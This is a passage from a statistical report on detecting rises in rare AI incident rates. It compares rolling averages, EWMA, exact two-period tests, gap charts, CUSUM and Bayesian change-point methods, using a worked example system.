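This distinction matters most for the 3-month window. After three months, the window contains only months at the new rate, but its expected total levels off at 4.5, below the limit of six. An alarm therefore requires an unusually bad quarter. From then on, the total is six or more about 30% of the time, and the alarm comes after an average of 7.1 months.

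The expected total reaches the three-standard-deviation limit 3√(r0 × W)/(r1 - r0) months after the rate rises, but only if the window is at least that long. With a shorter window, the expected total stops rising before it reaches the limit, because the window already contains only months at the new rate. The example system needs a window of at least four and a half months. If the rate only doubled, the window would have to be at least 18 months long.

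### Movements that come from the averaging

A rolling average can also move when nothing has happened. From one month to the next, it changes by

(newest month's count - count of the month that leaves the window)/W

Each month, the 12-month total changes by the new month's count minus the count for the same month a year earlier, which drops out. Suppose the example system had four incidents in March last year and has two this March. The total falls by two, although two incidents in a month is four times the baseline average. The chart would show this fall as an improvement even if the incident rate had just tripled.

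Cranfield University's *Data Democratisation and the Trouble with Rolling Averages* (2017) describes how rolling averages can mislead managers. An English police force took action against shoplifting in June 2013, and the monthly figures were low from then on. The 12-month average appeared to show a special change only in February 2014, eight months later, when the high months from before the action had dropped out of the window. A manager relying on the average would have looked for a cause in February instead of June.

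An EWMA avoids this fault because no count leaves the average all at once. When a = 2/13, a cluster of four incidents loses about 15% of its remaining weight each month, so the average declines smoothly after the cluster instead of dropping a year later.

Averaging also makes random data appear to have a pattern. In *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes*, Slutzky (1937) took the last digits of winning numbers in a Soviet government lottery and added them up ten at a time, moving forward one digit for each new sum. The digits were random, but the sums rose and fell in waves. He plotted a stretch of the sums beside an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877, and the two curves looked alike.

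The waves arise because neighbouring averages share most of their data. Two neighbouring sums of n numbers have n - 1 of them in common, so their correlation is (n - 1)/n. For a 12-month average this is 11/12, or 0.92, and even averages six months apart have a correlation of 0.5. Mahon and Davies (2009), in *The Meaning of Slutsky*, call this the Slutsky-Yule effect and credit the British statistician George Udny Yule with reaching the same finding independently in 1927. In Yule's model, each value depends on the values before it plus a random shock. An EWMA works in much the same way, so it produces waves too. With a = 2/13, the correlation between its neighbouring values is 0.85.

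A rolling total that stays high can be mistaken for confirmation that the incident rate has risen. Suppose the example system is still at its baseline rate, but its 12-month total has reached nine or more by chance, which is at least 50% above average. The probability that the total is still nine or more next month is 78%, compared with 15% if the two totals were independent. A false episode lasts between four and five months on average, long enough to be reported as a continuing rise at several monthly meetings. To confirm a rise, an operator has to look only at incidents that have occurred since the alarm.

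Such waves occur even when the incident rate is constant, so they are no evidence of a change. Some economists object to calling them spurious. Pollock (2014), in *Cycles, Syllogisms and Semantics*, points out that a random series already contains cycles of every length, so an average amplifies some and suppresses others without creating any. He accepts the looser wording for examples like Slutzky's and directs his criticism at claims about the filters economists now use to remove trends. His correction is mathematically sound, but it doesn't help an operator tell whether the incident rate has changed.

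### Centred averages and annual totals

A centred average removes the lag by using as many months after a date as before it. Pollock explains that a filter shifts peaks and troughs in time unless its weights are symmetrical about a central point. At the latest month, the later data needed for this symmetry does not exist yet. The manual page *Moving Averages and Exponential Smoothing* for SHAZAM, a statistics program, therefore defines a centred 5-point average only from the third observation to the third from last. A centred 13-month average has no value for the most recent six months, which are the months someone monitoring incidents cares about.

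Centred averages are useful for studying history, but they can exaggerate how much warning there was. If the rate steps up in July, a centred 13-month average starts to rise in January, because the January value includes data through July. A reader may conclude that the operator missed six months of warning signs, even though the rate did not rise until July.

An annual total is a 12-month rolling count computed only once a year. When the year ends, its data are six months old on average, and just before the next total appears, they are 18 months old on average. Publishing once a year can therefore add up to a year to the lag, not counting the time it takes to prepare the report.

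The delay depends heavily on when in the year the change occurs. If the example system's rate triples on 1 January, the year's expected total is 18 instead of six, and the operator would be very unlikely to miss the increase at the year's end. If the rate triples on 1 November, the expected total is only eight. Even at the original rate, about a quarter of years would have eight or more incidents, so the operator would probably not notice the change until the end of the following year, 14 months after it happened.

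Publishing more often is the easiest remedy. The AI Incident Database publishes annual counts and periodic roundups. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) listed 148 new incident entries for May to July 2026 and came out 11 days after the period ended, so readers did not have to wait until 2027 for the number. The total is based on when editors added the entries, so it can't be compared directly with totals by year of occurrence.

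### A smoothed count in the AI Index

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, charts the monthly number of AI incidents in the OECD's news-based monitor. The count peaked at 435 in January 2026, the last month on the chart, which was a third higher than the six-month moving average of 326 for that month.

Assuming that the average covers the six months up to January, the previous five months averaged (6 × 326 - 435)/5, or about 304. The two published numbers fit very different histories:

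- The count may have stayed near 304 for five months and then jumped to 435 in January.
- It may have risen steadily by about 44 a month, from 217 in August to 435 in January. In that case it doubled in five months, and the average lagged by the 2.5 months that the formula predicts.

A reader with only the average and the peak can't tell whether to look for something unusual in January or whether the pace had been increasing since the summer. The chart also prints the monthly counts, which a reader can use to check which happened.

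When Help Net Security repeated the figures, it gave the peak of 435 and "a sustained average above 300 over recent months" but left out the length of the averaging window. An average of 326 is consistent with either a plateau or the steady rise, in which two of the six months were below 300, but "sustained" suggests a plateau.

Averaging probably added more delay here than data collection did. The OECD processes news events one to four days after they happen, while a six-month average lags a steady rise by two and a half months. The November 2024 change in classification method does not affect the comparison, because all six months came after it.

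These are counts of news coverage, so they do not measure the rate of harm per use. Chance variation is relatively small for counts in the hundreds. If events were independent, monthly counts averaging 304 would have a standard deviation of only about 17, so 435 is far outside Poisson variation. News stories do cluster, but the monthly figures are still informative without smoothing. The six-month average makes the chart smoother but delays the signal by two and a half months.

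### When smoothing helps

The case for smoothing is much stronger when incidents are rare. NIST's *What are Moving Average or Smoothing Techniques?*, a page in the US standards institute's engineering handbook, recommends smoothing because it reduces random variation and shows the underlying trend more clearly. The example system's monthly count has a baseline average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the random variation is larger than the quantity being measured. Averaging over 12 months reduces the standard deviation to 0.20, or 41% of the baseline, and averaging over 60 months reduces it to 18% of the baseline.

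Random variation in a rolling average falls with the square root of the window length, while the lag grows roughly in proportion to the length. Halving the random variation therefore takes a window four times as long, which roughly quadruples the lag.

Smoothing also protects against overreaction. In *Smoothing Signals for Decision Sensemaking*, Zhu describes companies that react to random changes in weekly demand, and argues that acting too quickly can do as much harm as acting too slowly. An operator who suspended a service after every month with two incidents would do so about once every 11 months even if the underlying rate had not risen. Staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. When incidents are severe, however, acting too slowly does more harm than acting too quickly.

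A rolling count can also be a good detector if it has a suitable limit. The next table adds a 3-month total, checked every month, to the single-month rules from the start of the report. The delays assume that the earlier months in the window had the baseline rate.

| Rule for the example system | False-alarm interval | Average detection delay after the rate triples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more in one month | 70 months | 5.2 months |
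| 5 or more in three months | 85 months | 4.6 months |
| 6 or more in three months | 313 months | 7.1 months |
| 4 or more in one month | 571 months | 15.2 months |

An alarm set at five incidents in three months produces fewer false alarms and detects a rise sooner than one set at three incidents in one month. For rare incidents, the latest month alone contains too little information, so the advice to avoid rolling averages and look only at that month is wrong.

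None of these four rules matches the operator's requirement of one false alarm in 120 months. Counts are whole numbers, so there are gaps between the available limits, especially in short windows. An EWMA can take many more values, so the operator can set its limit more precisely.

An EWMA becomes a control chart when the operator compares each new value with a limit chosen in advance. The calculation is the same as for the summary. Weiß (2023), in *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity*, starts the average at the baseline and chooses the limits by simulation to give the required average time between false alarms. If the weight on the newest value is 1, the chart uses only the newest month and is the same as the single-month rule.

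For the example system with a = 2/13, the three-standard-deviation limit is 1.11 incidents a month, the same as for a 12-month average. The expected EWMA crosses it six months after the rate triples, compared with eight for the rolling average. The false-alarm intervals may differ because successive EWMA values are less correlated than successive rolling averages. An operator should therefore follow Weiß and set the limit directly from the false-alarm interval.

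Inertia may also delay detection: if a long quiet spell has pulled the EWMA well below the baseline, it has further to climb when the rate rises. Weiß compared changes at the start of monitoring with changes after up to 100 periods and found little difference. But his lowest baseline was two incidents per period, four times the example system's, and quiet spells matter more when most periods have no incidents.

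He also found that detection can be slow when the change is small. The EWMA took an average of 106 periods to detect a rise from two per period to 2.25, with a weight of 0.1 and a false alarm every 369 periods on average. It was still the best of the charts he compared for detecting a simple change in the average. He did not include cumulative-sum charts, which also accumulate evidence.

The limit gives the intended false alarm rate only if the counts follow the model used to set it. Weiß repeated the simulation with counts that had the same average but a variance two thirds larger than the Poisson model allows, as might happen if some incidents shared a cause. The average time between false alarms fell from 369 periods to between 90 and 95. With a similar reduction, an operator who expected one false alarm in ten years would get one about every two and a half years.

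## Tests for a handful of incidents

A smoothed chart can show an apparent rise, but not how likely chance alone would be to produce it. With a handful of incidents, the operator can calculate that probability exactly from the Poisson model, without the large-sample approximations used in many standard tests.

### Comparing two periods

Suppose the operator wants to compare the months before an update with the months after it. If the rate has not changed, each incident is equally likely to fall anywhere in the combined exposure. Given n incidents in total, each one lands in the later period with probability s, the later period's share of the exposure. The later count therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that shows heads with probability s. The one-sided p-value is the probability of a later count at least as high as the observed count x:

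p-value = sum over j from x to n of C(n, j) × s^j × (1 - s)^(n - j)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j incidents out of n. The baseline rate does not appear in the formula, so the operator does not need to know it. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) points out that the test works the same way at any underlying rate.

With equal exposure, s is one half. If incidents rise from two to six, there are eight in total and 256 equally likely ways to divide them between the periods. In 37 of these, at least six fall in the later period, so the p-value is 37/256, or 0.14. A rise from three to nine gives 0.07, and a rise from four to 12 gives 0.04.

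All three are threefold rises, and they are the average counts the example system would produce in the four, six and eight months before and after the change. An operator who compares equal periods and requires a p-value below 0.05 would typically wait about eight months, during which there would be about eight more serious incidents than at the old rate.

A longer record before the update makes a rise easier to detect. If the system had 12 incidents in the 24 months before the update and six in the four months after it, s is 4/28 and the p-value is 0.034. If the operator knew the baseline was exactly 0.5 incidents a month, the p-value for six incidents in four months would be 0.017. Changes in use matter just as much. If use doubled after the update, s is 2/3 for two periods of equal length, and a rise from two incidents to six has a p-value of 0.47.

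The same reasoning shows how often the test would detect a real rise. If exposure is equal and the later rate is R times the earlier one, each incident falls in the later period with probability R/(1 + R). *Fiducial, confidence and objective Bayesian posterior distributions for a multidimensional parameter* (2016) sets out this result. If the rate triples, this probability is three quarters.

| Total incidents in two equal periods | Later count needed for p below 0.05 | p-value at that count | Chance of reaching it if the rate tripled |
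|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | impossible | – | – |
| 5 | 5 | 0.031 | 24% |
| 8 | 7 | 0.035 | 37% |
| 12 | 10 | 0.019 | 39% |
| 16 | 12 | 0.038 | 63% |

With fewer than about 15 incidents, the test misses a tripled rate more often than it finds one, so a p-value of 0.14 is no reason to conclude that the rate is stable. With 12 incidents, the test detects a tripled rate only slightly more often than with eight, because counts are whole numbers. Nine out of 12 just fails the 5% standard, so significance requires 10.

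### Choosing the periods and repeating the test

These p-values are valid only if the operator fixes both periods before seeing the counts and runs the test once. If someone instead looks at a record of eight incidents and starts the second period where the later incidents seem densest, a false alarm is more likely. Even if the rate never changed, at least one dividing line between the periods would give a p-value of 0.05 or less about 21% of the time.

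An analyst who doesn't know when the rate changed can test every possible date and correct for having searched. *Exact Tests for Offline Changepoint Detection in Multichannel Binary and Count Data* (2020) calculates a p-value for each date and takes the smallest. It then compares that value with the smallest p-value from each of 50,000 simulated records without a change. In its simulations, the corrected test performed well with as few as ten periods of Poisson counts, and better than the large-sample tests.

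*Minimax and adaptive tests for detecting abrupt and possibly transitory changes* (Fromont, Grela and Le Guével, 2021) derives how much harder a rise is to detect when its date is unknown. For a lasting rise of unknown size, the smallest rise a test can reliably find grows by a factor of only √(log log L), where L measures the amount of data. For a temporary rise whose date and length are both unknown, the factor is √(log L), which is larger, so a temporary fault is harder to find than a lasting one.

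Repeating the test causes a different problem, because anyone who keeps testing will eventually raise a false alarm. *The Use of Control Charts in Health-Care and Public-Health Surveillance* (Woodall, 2006) makes this point and describes a hospital chart that Poloniecki and colleagues published in 1998. After every operation, they compared the death rate in the most recent patients with the rate in all earlier patients. The recent group was large enough that 16 deaths were expected. The chart crossed its 99% limit at operations 1,651 and 2,189. Poloniecki and colleagues acknowledged that this was not a formal significance test, because they had not allowed for the number of tests. The hospital therefore could not work out from the 99% limit how often to expect a false alarm.

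A monthly check needs limits based on the false-alarm interval instead. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012) uses simulation to set such limits for an exact test repeated after every observation. When events occurred in only 1% of observations, limits designed for a false alarm every 500 observations produced one about every 1,000. The test was stricter than intended, which would also make it slower to detect a rise.

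### Gaps between incidents

A test can also use the time between incidents, which avoids dividing the record into calendar periods. If incidents follow the Poisson model at rate r, the probability that the next one comes within time t is 1 - e^(-rt). For the example system at baseline, the average gap is 61 days, and a gap under three days has a probability of about 5%. With six incidents a year, such a gap occurs by chance about once every three and a half years. Even after the rate triples, only 14% of gaps are that short, so a single short gap is weak evidence about whether the rate has risen.

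Several short gaps in a row are stronger evidence than one. Four consecutive gaps total less than t days exactly when at least four more incidents occur within t days of the first one, so the Poisson formula gives the probability. At the baseline rate, there is about a 0.5% chance that four consecutive gaps total less than 41 days, which would put five incidents within that period.

The warning about choosing periods also applies to runs of gaps. In ten years the example system has about 60 incidents, and so more than 50 overlapping runs of four gaps. The chance that at least one of these runs is under 41 days could be as high as 28%, so an operator who picks out the shortest run can't quote the 0.5% chance for a single run.

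### Charts that plot the gaps

Hospitals turned to gap charts because ordinary control charts work badly for rare events. Benneyan (2001), in *Design, Use, and Performance of Statistical Control Charts for Clinical Process Improvement*, advises that each point on a chart of counts should cover enough exposure for three to five expected events. For the example system, each point would cover six to ten months. He also recommends plotting at least 25 points before concluding that a process is stable, which would take more than 12 years.

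The *g-chart* instead plots the number of uses between consecutive events, such as operations between infections, so every event adds a point. It assumes each use carries the same small, independent risk p. The number of uses before the next event then has a geometric distribution, in which the probability of exactly k safe uses followed by an event is (1 - p)^k × p. The example system averages ten million conversations between incidents, so a gap under about 513,000 conversations has a 5% probability. If use doubles and the risk per conversation stays the same, incidents come closer together in time but not in conversations, so growth in use does not appear on the chart as a rise in risk.

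The usual lower limit, three standard deviations below the average, is useless on a chart of gaps between incidents. The standard deviation of a geometrically distributed gap is about as large as its mean, so the limit would be negative and no gap could fall below it. Benneyan therefore recommends calculating the limits from the geometric distribution to detect a rising rate.

The *t-chart* plots the time between events and assumes constant exposure, so that gaps follow the exponential distribution used above. In 1994, Lloyd Nelson proposed raising each gap to the power 1/3.6, which makes the skewed distribution close to a bell curve. Standard limits can then be used, but they are very loose for detecting a rise. In the example system, a gap must be shorter than about five minutes to cross the lower limit. Users can add a rule such as eight consecutive points on the same side of the centre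 line. The probability that any given eight consecutive gaps all fall below the line is about 0.4% at baseline and 34% after the rate triples.

A chart of the sum of r gaps adds up each successive set of r gaps and raises an alarm when the total is too short. Each limit in the table below gives the example system one false alarm in 120 months. The delays assume that the rate triples just as a new set begins.

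| Gaps in each set | Alarm if they total less than | Chance that a set triggers an alarm after the rate triples | Average detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day | 5% | 13.6 months |
| 2 | 17 days | 21% | 6.4 months |
| 3 | 50 days | 44% | 4.5 months |
| 4 | 92 days | 66% | 4.0 months |

If the rate triples partway through a set, the older gaps weaken the evidence, and the average delay for the four-gap chart can be as long as 5.7 months. This is similar to the delay with the better rolling totals, so recording gaps does not by itself make detection much faster. The 41-day limit would be a poor choice for this chart because the average delay would be 18 months, although it would produce a false alarm only about once in 133 years.

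All these limits depend on the baseline rate, which operators rarely know, as *Bayesian Monitoring of Times Between Events* (2017) points out. If the operator estimated 0.5 incidents a month from 12 incidents in two years, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.87. At that rate, the four-gap chart would raise an alarm about every 17 months even if the system had not changed. Late reports also affect gap charts, because an incident recorded late splits a gap into two shorter ones.

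### The sets method for rare birth defects

Birth-defect monitoring developed after the sedative thalidomide had harmed thousands of babies. Milham's *Congenital Malformation Surveillance System Based on Vital Records* reports that West Germany had a substantial excess of malformations for at least a year before the drug was withdrawn. The cases were so scattered that any one doctor was unlikely to see many.

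In 1978 Rina Chen proposed the *sets method*, which a hospital could apply as each case of a given malformation occurred. Staff count the births between successive cases and raise an alarm if n counts in a row are below a fixed number k. The method assumes that staff record every birth in order and that the baseline risk is constant.

For the example system, a rule that raises an alarm after four successive gaps of under 32 days gives one false alarm in 120 months. Starting from an incident, it detects the tripled rate after an average of 5.0 months. The rule needs no calculation once the limits are chosen, but it discards information. It treats a gap of one day the same as a gap of 31 days, and a gap of 33 days restarts the count even if the three gaps before it were short.

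In *The relative efficiency of the sets and the cusum techniques* (1987), Chen used simulated data to compare the sets method with a cumulative-sum chart (CUSUM), which keeps a running total of evidence. Chen updated the CUSUM once a month, which put it at a disadvantage because monthly updating ignores when in the month each case occurred. In *A comparison of surveillance methods for small incidence rates* (2008), Sego, Woodall and Reynolds updated the CUSUM after every birth. It detected increases faster than the sets method and two modified versions of that method in all but a few of the many scenarios they examined.

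### A published comparison of delays

In *Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring*, Fang, Khoo and Lee (2013) calculated how many events each of several gap charts needs to detect a higher rate. They assumed exponentially distributed gaps and a known baseline, and set every chart to give one false alarm per 500 events on average. The last chart in the table is an EWMA of the gaps, with its weight chosen separately for each size of rise.

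| Chart | Events needed to detect a doubled rate | Events needed to detect a fivefold rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single gap | 250.5 | 100.5 |
| Sum of 2 gaps | 133.4 | 25.5 |
| Sum of 3 gaps | 81.4 | 11.1 |
| Sum of 4 gaps | 56.3 | 7.4 |
| EWMA of gaps | 18.6 | 6.9 |

The sum of four gaps detects a fivefold rise almost as well as the EWMA, but it takes three times as many events to detect a doubled rate. In the example system, a doubled rate would mean one incident a month, so the delay would be about 56 months with the sum of four gaps and 19 months with the EWMA. These charts are set to give one false alarm per 500 incidents, which would take 83 years at the baseline rate. An operator who accepts one false alarm in ten years could use much more sensitive charts and detect the doubling sooner.

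Some published delays are shorter than an operator should expect because they were calculated with the rate already high when monitoring began. Fang and colleagues also designed a chart that signals when short sums of five gaps recur close together. It detected a doubled rate after 10.4 events if the rate was high from the start, but after 18.6 if the rate rose after the chart had been running for a while. The EWMA needed about 18 events in both cases. Sego and colleagues used delays for a rise that comes after monitoring begins, because an operator usually starts monitoring before anything has gone wrong.

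### When a running method is needed

The two-period test suits a single question, such as whether the rate rose after a particular update, if the operator did not choose the date by looking at the incidents. It is also safer when the baseline is uncertain, because it does not require one. A gap chart or the sets method can be enough when staff must check each incident by hand and would act only on a very large rise.

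If the rate could rise at any time and the operator will keep checking, a running method is better. Woodall recommends the CUSUM for detecting lasting changes as data arrive, and change-point methods for examining past records. A running method has the greatest advantage for moderate rises, where no single gap or short run of gaps stands out and evidence must build up over many incidents.

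## Cumulative-sum charts and other change-point methods

E. S. Page introduced the cumulative-sum chart (CUSUM) in 1954 for factory inspection. It keeps a running total with no fixed window, so evidence of a higher rate stays in the total until enough quiet months cancel it out.

### Deriving the chart from the likelihood ratio

Suppose a month has X incidents. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that count at a higher rate r1 divided by its probability at the baseline rate r0. The factorials in the Poisson formula cancel, which leaves

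(r1/r0)^X × e^(-(r1 - r0))

For the example system, where the rate triples from 0.5 to 1.5, the ratio is 3^X/e. A month without an incident gives 0.37, which favours the baseline. One incident gives 1.10, which favours neither rate, and two give 3.3.

If the months are independent, the ratio for several months is the product of the monthly ratios, so their logarithms add up. The logarithm for one month is X ln(r1/r0) - (r1 - r0). Dividing by ln(r1/r0) expresses the evidence in incidents:

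X - k, where k = (r1 - r0)/ln(r1/r0)

Each month therefore adds its count to the total and subtracts k, and the total returns to zero whenever it would become negative:

S = max(0, S + X - k)

For the example system, k is 1/ln 3, or 0.91. This lies between the two rates, so S tends to fall at the baseline rate and rise at the tripled rate.

The chart needs the reset because nobody knows when the rate will change. Without it, the total would fall by 0.41 a month on average at baseline and be 49 below zero after ten years. If the rate then tripled, the total would take about seven years just to climb back to zero.

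The same derivation works without dividing time into months. *Detecting changes in dynamic events over networks* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2016) gives the log-likelihood of n events in time t at a constant rate μ as n ln μ - μt. Its value at r1 minus its value at r0 is n ln(r1/r0) - (r1 - r0)t. In this version, S falls steadily by k a month and rises by one at each incident, so an alarm can come on the day of an incident instead of at the end of the month.

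### A worked example

Suppose the example system runs for a year at its baseline rate, with monthly incident counts of 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 2 and 0. The rate then triples, and the next six months have 2, 1, 3, 1, 2 and 1 incidents. The alarm threshold for S is ln(120)/ln(3), or 4.36.

In the first ten months, each incident raises S to 0.09 and the next quiet month resets it to zero. The table continues from there.

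| Month | Incidents | S at the end of the month | Incidents in the last 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2 | 1.09 | – |
| 12 | 0 | 0.18 | 6 |
| 13 (first at the tripled rate) | 2 | 1.27 | 8 |
| 14 | 1 | 1.36 | 8 |
| 15 | 3 | 3.45 | 11 |
| 16 | 1 | 3.54 | 11 |
| 17 | 2 | 4.63 (alarm) | 13 |
| 18 | 1 | 4.72 | 14 (alarm) |

The CUSUM raises an alarm in the fifth month after the change. The 12-month rolling count takes one month longer to reach its three-standard-deviation limit of 14.

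This does not show that the CUSUM is faster, because it is a single invented record and the two rules have different false-alarm intervals. The rolling rule gives a false alarm about once in 57 years, and the CUSUM, by a calculation from the Poisson probabilities, about once in 65 years. With the looser limit of 12 incidents, which still meets the operator's requirement, the rolling count would also have raised an alarm in the fifth month.

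S also equals the largest excess of incidents over k per month in any run of months ending in the present month. The chart therefore signals an alarm when, for any t, the latest t months contain at least 4.36 + 0.91t incidents. For example, six incidents in one month, eight in four months, ten in six months or 16 in 12 months would trigger an alarm. A CUSUM is equivalent to checking rolling counts of every length at once, each against its own limit.

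The chart also estimates the change point as the month after S was last at zero. In this record, that is month 11, two months too early, because two incidents happened to fall in that month. An operator looking for a faulty update should therefore also check updates shortly before and after the estimated date.

### What the threshold guarantees

At the baseline rate, the likelihood ratio for a month averages 1. A product of these ratios starting in any given month therefore has at most a 1 in 120 chance of ever reaching 120. In 1971, Gary Lorden used this property to prove that a CUSUM with a threshold of 120 has a false-alarm interval of at least 120 months. Taking the logarithm of this threshold and dividing by ln 3 gives 4.36 incidents.

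The actual interval is about 780 months, far longer than guaranteed, partly because S moves in jumps and usually passes the threshold by a wide margin. With this threshold, the average detection delay after the rate triples is 8.0 months, starting from S = 0. A lower threshold, calculated exactly, still meets the operator's requirement and cuts the average delay to a little over five months.

### Comparisons with other charts

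Simulations of many records are a better basis for choosing a chart than a single example. *A comparison of CUSUM, EWMA, and temporal scan statistics* (2010) tested these methods on simulated Poisson counts. A temporal scan statistic is the largest count in any window of a given length, so a rolling count with an alarm limit is a simple scan. The CUSUM and EWMA generally outperformed the scan methods. Of the two, the CUSUM did better with large, late shifts and the EWMA with small, early ones.

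These results favour the CUSUM for the example system, because a tripled rate is a large shift and an operator hopes that any change will come late. *Univariate and Multivariate Surveillance Methods for Detecting Increases in Incidence Rates* also found that a CUSUM tended to be more effective than a scan on data that record whether each case had an event.

### What the optimality theorems prove

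Lorden judged a monitoring rule by its worst-case delay, which is the average delay when the change comes in the least favourable month, after the least favourable record. A CUSUM's average delay is longest when the change comes while S is at zero. Lorden proved that the ratio of this delay to the shortest possible worst-case delay tends to 1 as the required false-alarm interval grows without limit.

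In 1986, George Moustakides proved that the result holds exactly, not just in the limit. Whatever threshold a CUSUM uses, no rule with an equal or longer false-alarm interval has a shorter worst-case delay.

Both theorems assume that:

- counts in different months are independent
- the operator knows the baseline rate and the new rate exactly
- the rate jumps once and then stays at the new level.

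The theorems also allow other charts to do better in particular cases. They concern the worst case, so another rule can have a shorter delay when averaged over possible change dates. If the true new rate is not r1, the CUSUM designed for r1 is no longer optimal. An EWMA can therefore detect small, early shifts sooner than a CUSUM without contradicting either theorem.

An optimal rule can still be slow. The eight-month delay in the example comes from a rule that is optimal for its false-alarm interval.

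### When use changes

If use varies, the amount subtracted each month has to vary with it. With baseline and raised rates of λ0 and λ1 per unit of exposure, and exposure E in the month, the same derivation gives

S = max(0, S + X - kE), where k = (λ1 - λ0)/ln(λ1/λ0)

The example system has 0.1 incidents per million conversations at baseline and 0.3 after the change, so k is 0.18 per million. The chart subtracts 0.91 from S in a month with five million conversations, as before, and 1.46 in a month with eight million. Two incidents therefore raise S by a net 1.09 at five million conversations and 0.54 at eight million.

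A chart that ignores exposure can raise an alarm just because use has grown. If use doubled and the risk per conversation stayed the same, the system would average one incident a month, which is more than the fixed 0.91. S would drift upwards and raise an alarm after about two years on average.

Mei, Han and Tsui (2011) studied this problem for disease monitoring, where the population changes, in *Early Detection of a Change in Poisson Rate*. They proposed a family of generalised likelihood-ratio methods and proved them optimal in the limit. In their simulations, however, these methods were at times less efficient than two simpler families without such a proof. The example system has only about 60 incidents in ten years, which is far from the limit, so simulations with realistic numbers are a better guide than limit theorems.

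### When the size of the rise is unknown

A CUSUM designed for a tripled rate can detect other increases, but less efficiently. If the rate only doubles, from 0.5 to 1.0 incidents a month, S rises by 0.09 a month on average. With the threshold of 4.36, the alarm again takes about two years. An operator who needs to detect a doubling can design the chart for one, which lowers k to 0.72. The threshold must then be higher to keep the same false-alarm interval, which slows the response to larger increases.

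The generalised likelihood ratio avoids choosing r1 in advance. For every possible starting month, the analyst finds the rate that best fits the counts since then and compares it with the baseline. If the last t months had n incidents, and n is more than the expected r0 × t, the evidence on the logarithmic scale is

n ln(n/(r0 × t)) - (n - r0 × t)

The test statistic is the largest value over all starting months. In month 17 of the worked example, the best starting month is again month 11. The seven months from month 11 through month 17 had 11 incidents, which gives an estimated rate of 1.57 and a statistic of 5.10. The CUSUM is 5.08 on the same scale. The two are almost equal because the estimated rate is close to the CUSUM's assumed rate of 1.5.

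The methods differ more when the jump is large. Four incidents in one month give a generalised likelihood ratio of 4.82, just above ln(120), while the CUSUM needs six incidents in one month to raise an alarm. The generalised likelihood ratio method responds faster, but more combinations of dates and rates can trigger a false alarm, so the analyst must raise the threshold.

Fromont and colleagues show theoretically that, for a lasting rise in a completed record, searching makes detection harder by more than a constant factor only if both the date and the size of the rise are unknown. For a temporary rise of unknown date and length, searching makes detection harder by more than that even if the size is known. Their tests scan many possible windows and use a stricter threshold for each one to account for the number searched.

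Searching every possible starting point becomes slow when data arrive quickly. Kes Ward and colleagues developed Poisson-FOCuS to detect bursts of gamma rays on small satellites with little computing power. It gives the same answer as a search over all windows and sizes of increase, but keeps only the starting points that could still prove best. The operator of a single system with rare incidents would gain little from it, because ten years of monthly counts have only 120 possible starting months. The method is more useful for monitoring thousands of products or much more frequent minor events.

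Rates can also rise gradually, for example as users discover a new way to misuse a system. *Temporal control chart methods* studied Poisson rates that rise linearly. A generalised likelihood-ratio chart limited to recent windows generally detected these increases better than two modified CUSUMs, whether the increase began at the start of monitoring or later.

### When the baseline is unknown

Underestimating the baseline can make a CUSUM give false alarms much more often than intended. A two-year record with 12 incidents gives an estimate of 0.5 incidents a month, but it is also consistent with a true baseline of 0.87. If the true baseline were 0.87, a CUSUM designed for 0.5 would give a false alarm about every three and a half years instead of every 65 years.

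The operator could cautiously design the chart for a baseline of 0.87. But if the true baseline were 0.5 and the rate tripled to 1.5, the chart would take about two years on average to raise an alarm, because 1.5 is hard to distinguish from 0.87.

Ross and colleagues' method needs no baseline. It applies Fisher's exact test, which is closely related to the two-period test in the previous section, at every possible change point. In their simulations, it performed about as well as a CUSUM that was given both the old and the new rate.

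A long record is still needed despite that result. If the rate rises soon after launch, there may be too little earlier data for any comparison to detect the increase.

### Bayesian methods

A Bayesian monitor reports the probability that the rate has already changed. Albert Shiryaev developed the theory in the early 1960s. Suppose that each month has a small probability p of being the first month at the higher rate. If R is the odds that the change has happened by the end of one month, the odds a month later are

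new R = (R + p)/(1 - p) × likelihood ratio for the new month

The first factor allows for a change in the new month, and the second accounts for that month's incidents. The operator raises an alarm when the probability, R/(1 + R), passes a chosen level. If the assumed p and both rates are right, no other rule with the same probability of a false alarm has a shorter average delay.

The table applies this formula to the worked example, starting with R = 0, for two values of p.

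| Month | Incidents | Probability of a change if p is 1% | Probability of a change if p is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 13 (first at the tripled rate) | 2 | 12% | 1% |
| 14 | 1 | 14% | 2% |
| 15 | 3 | 64% | 14% |
| 16 | 1 | 67% | 16% |
| 17 | 2 | 87% | 39% |

A probability is easier to explain to decision-makers than a CUSUM value of 4.63. But with so few incidents, the probability depends heavily on p, and operators rarely have good evidence about how often an AI system becomes more dangerous. By month 17, someone who expects a change about every eight years would be nearly convinced that one had happened, while someone who expects one every 80 years would still think that unlikely.

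The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure does not require a choice of p. It adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting months, whereas the CUSUM uses only the largest. It guarantees a minimum false-alarm interval in the same way, with a threshold of 120 on the sum giving at least 120 months.

Ryan Adams and David MacKay published a method in 2007 that also doesn't require knowing the new rate in advance. It calculates a probability for each possible *run length*, the time since the last change, and estimates the current rate separately for each one. For Poisson counts, the natural starting assumption about a rate is a gamma distribution with shape a and rate parameter b, whose mean is a/b. After n incidents in t months, the parameters become a + n and b + t, so updating the distribution takes only two additions.

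With a = 1 and b = 2, the assumed mean is 0.5 incidents a month. If the last change was five months ago and nine incidents have occurred since, the parameters become 10 and 7. The estimated rate is 10/7, or about 1.4 incidents a month, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 2.4. This is lower than the raw average of 1.8 because the starting assumption pulls the estimate towards 0.5.

The method detects falls as well as rises, so an alarm should depend on the probability that the current rate is above the baseline. It also has no built-in false-alarm interval, so the operator has to simulate records in which the rate doesn't change and count how often the alarm occurs.

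### Guarantees under weaker assumptions

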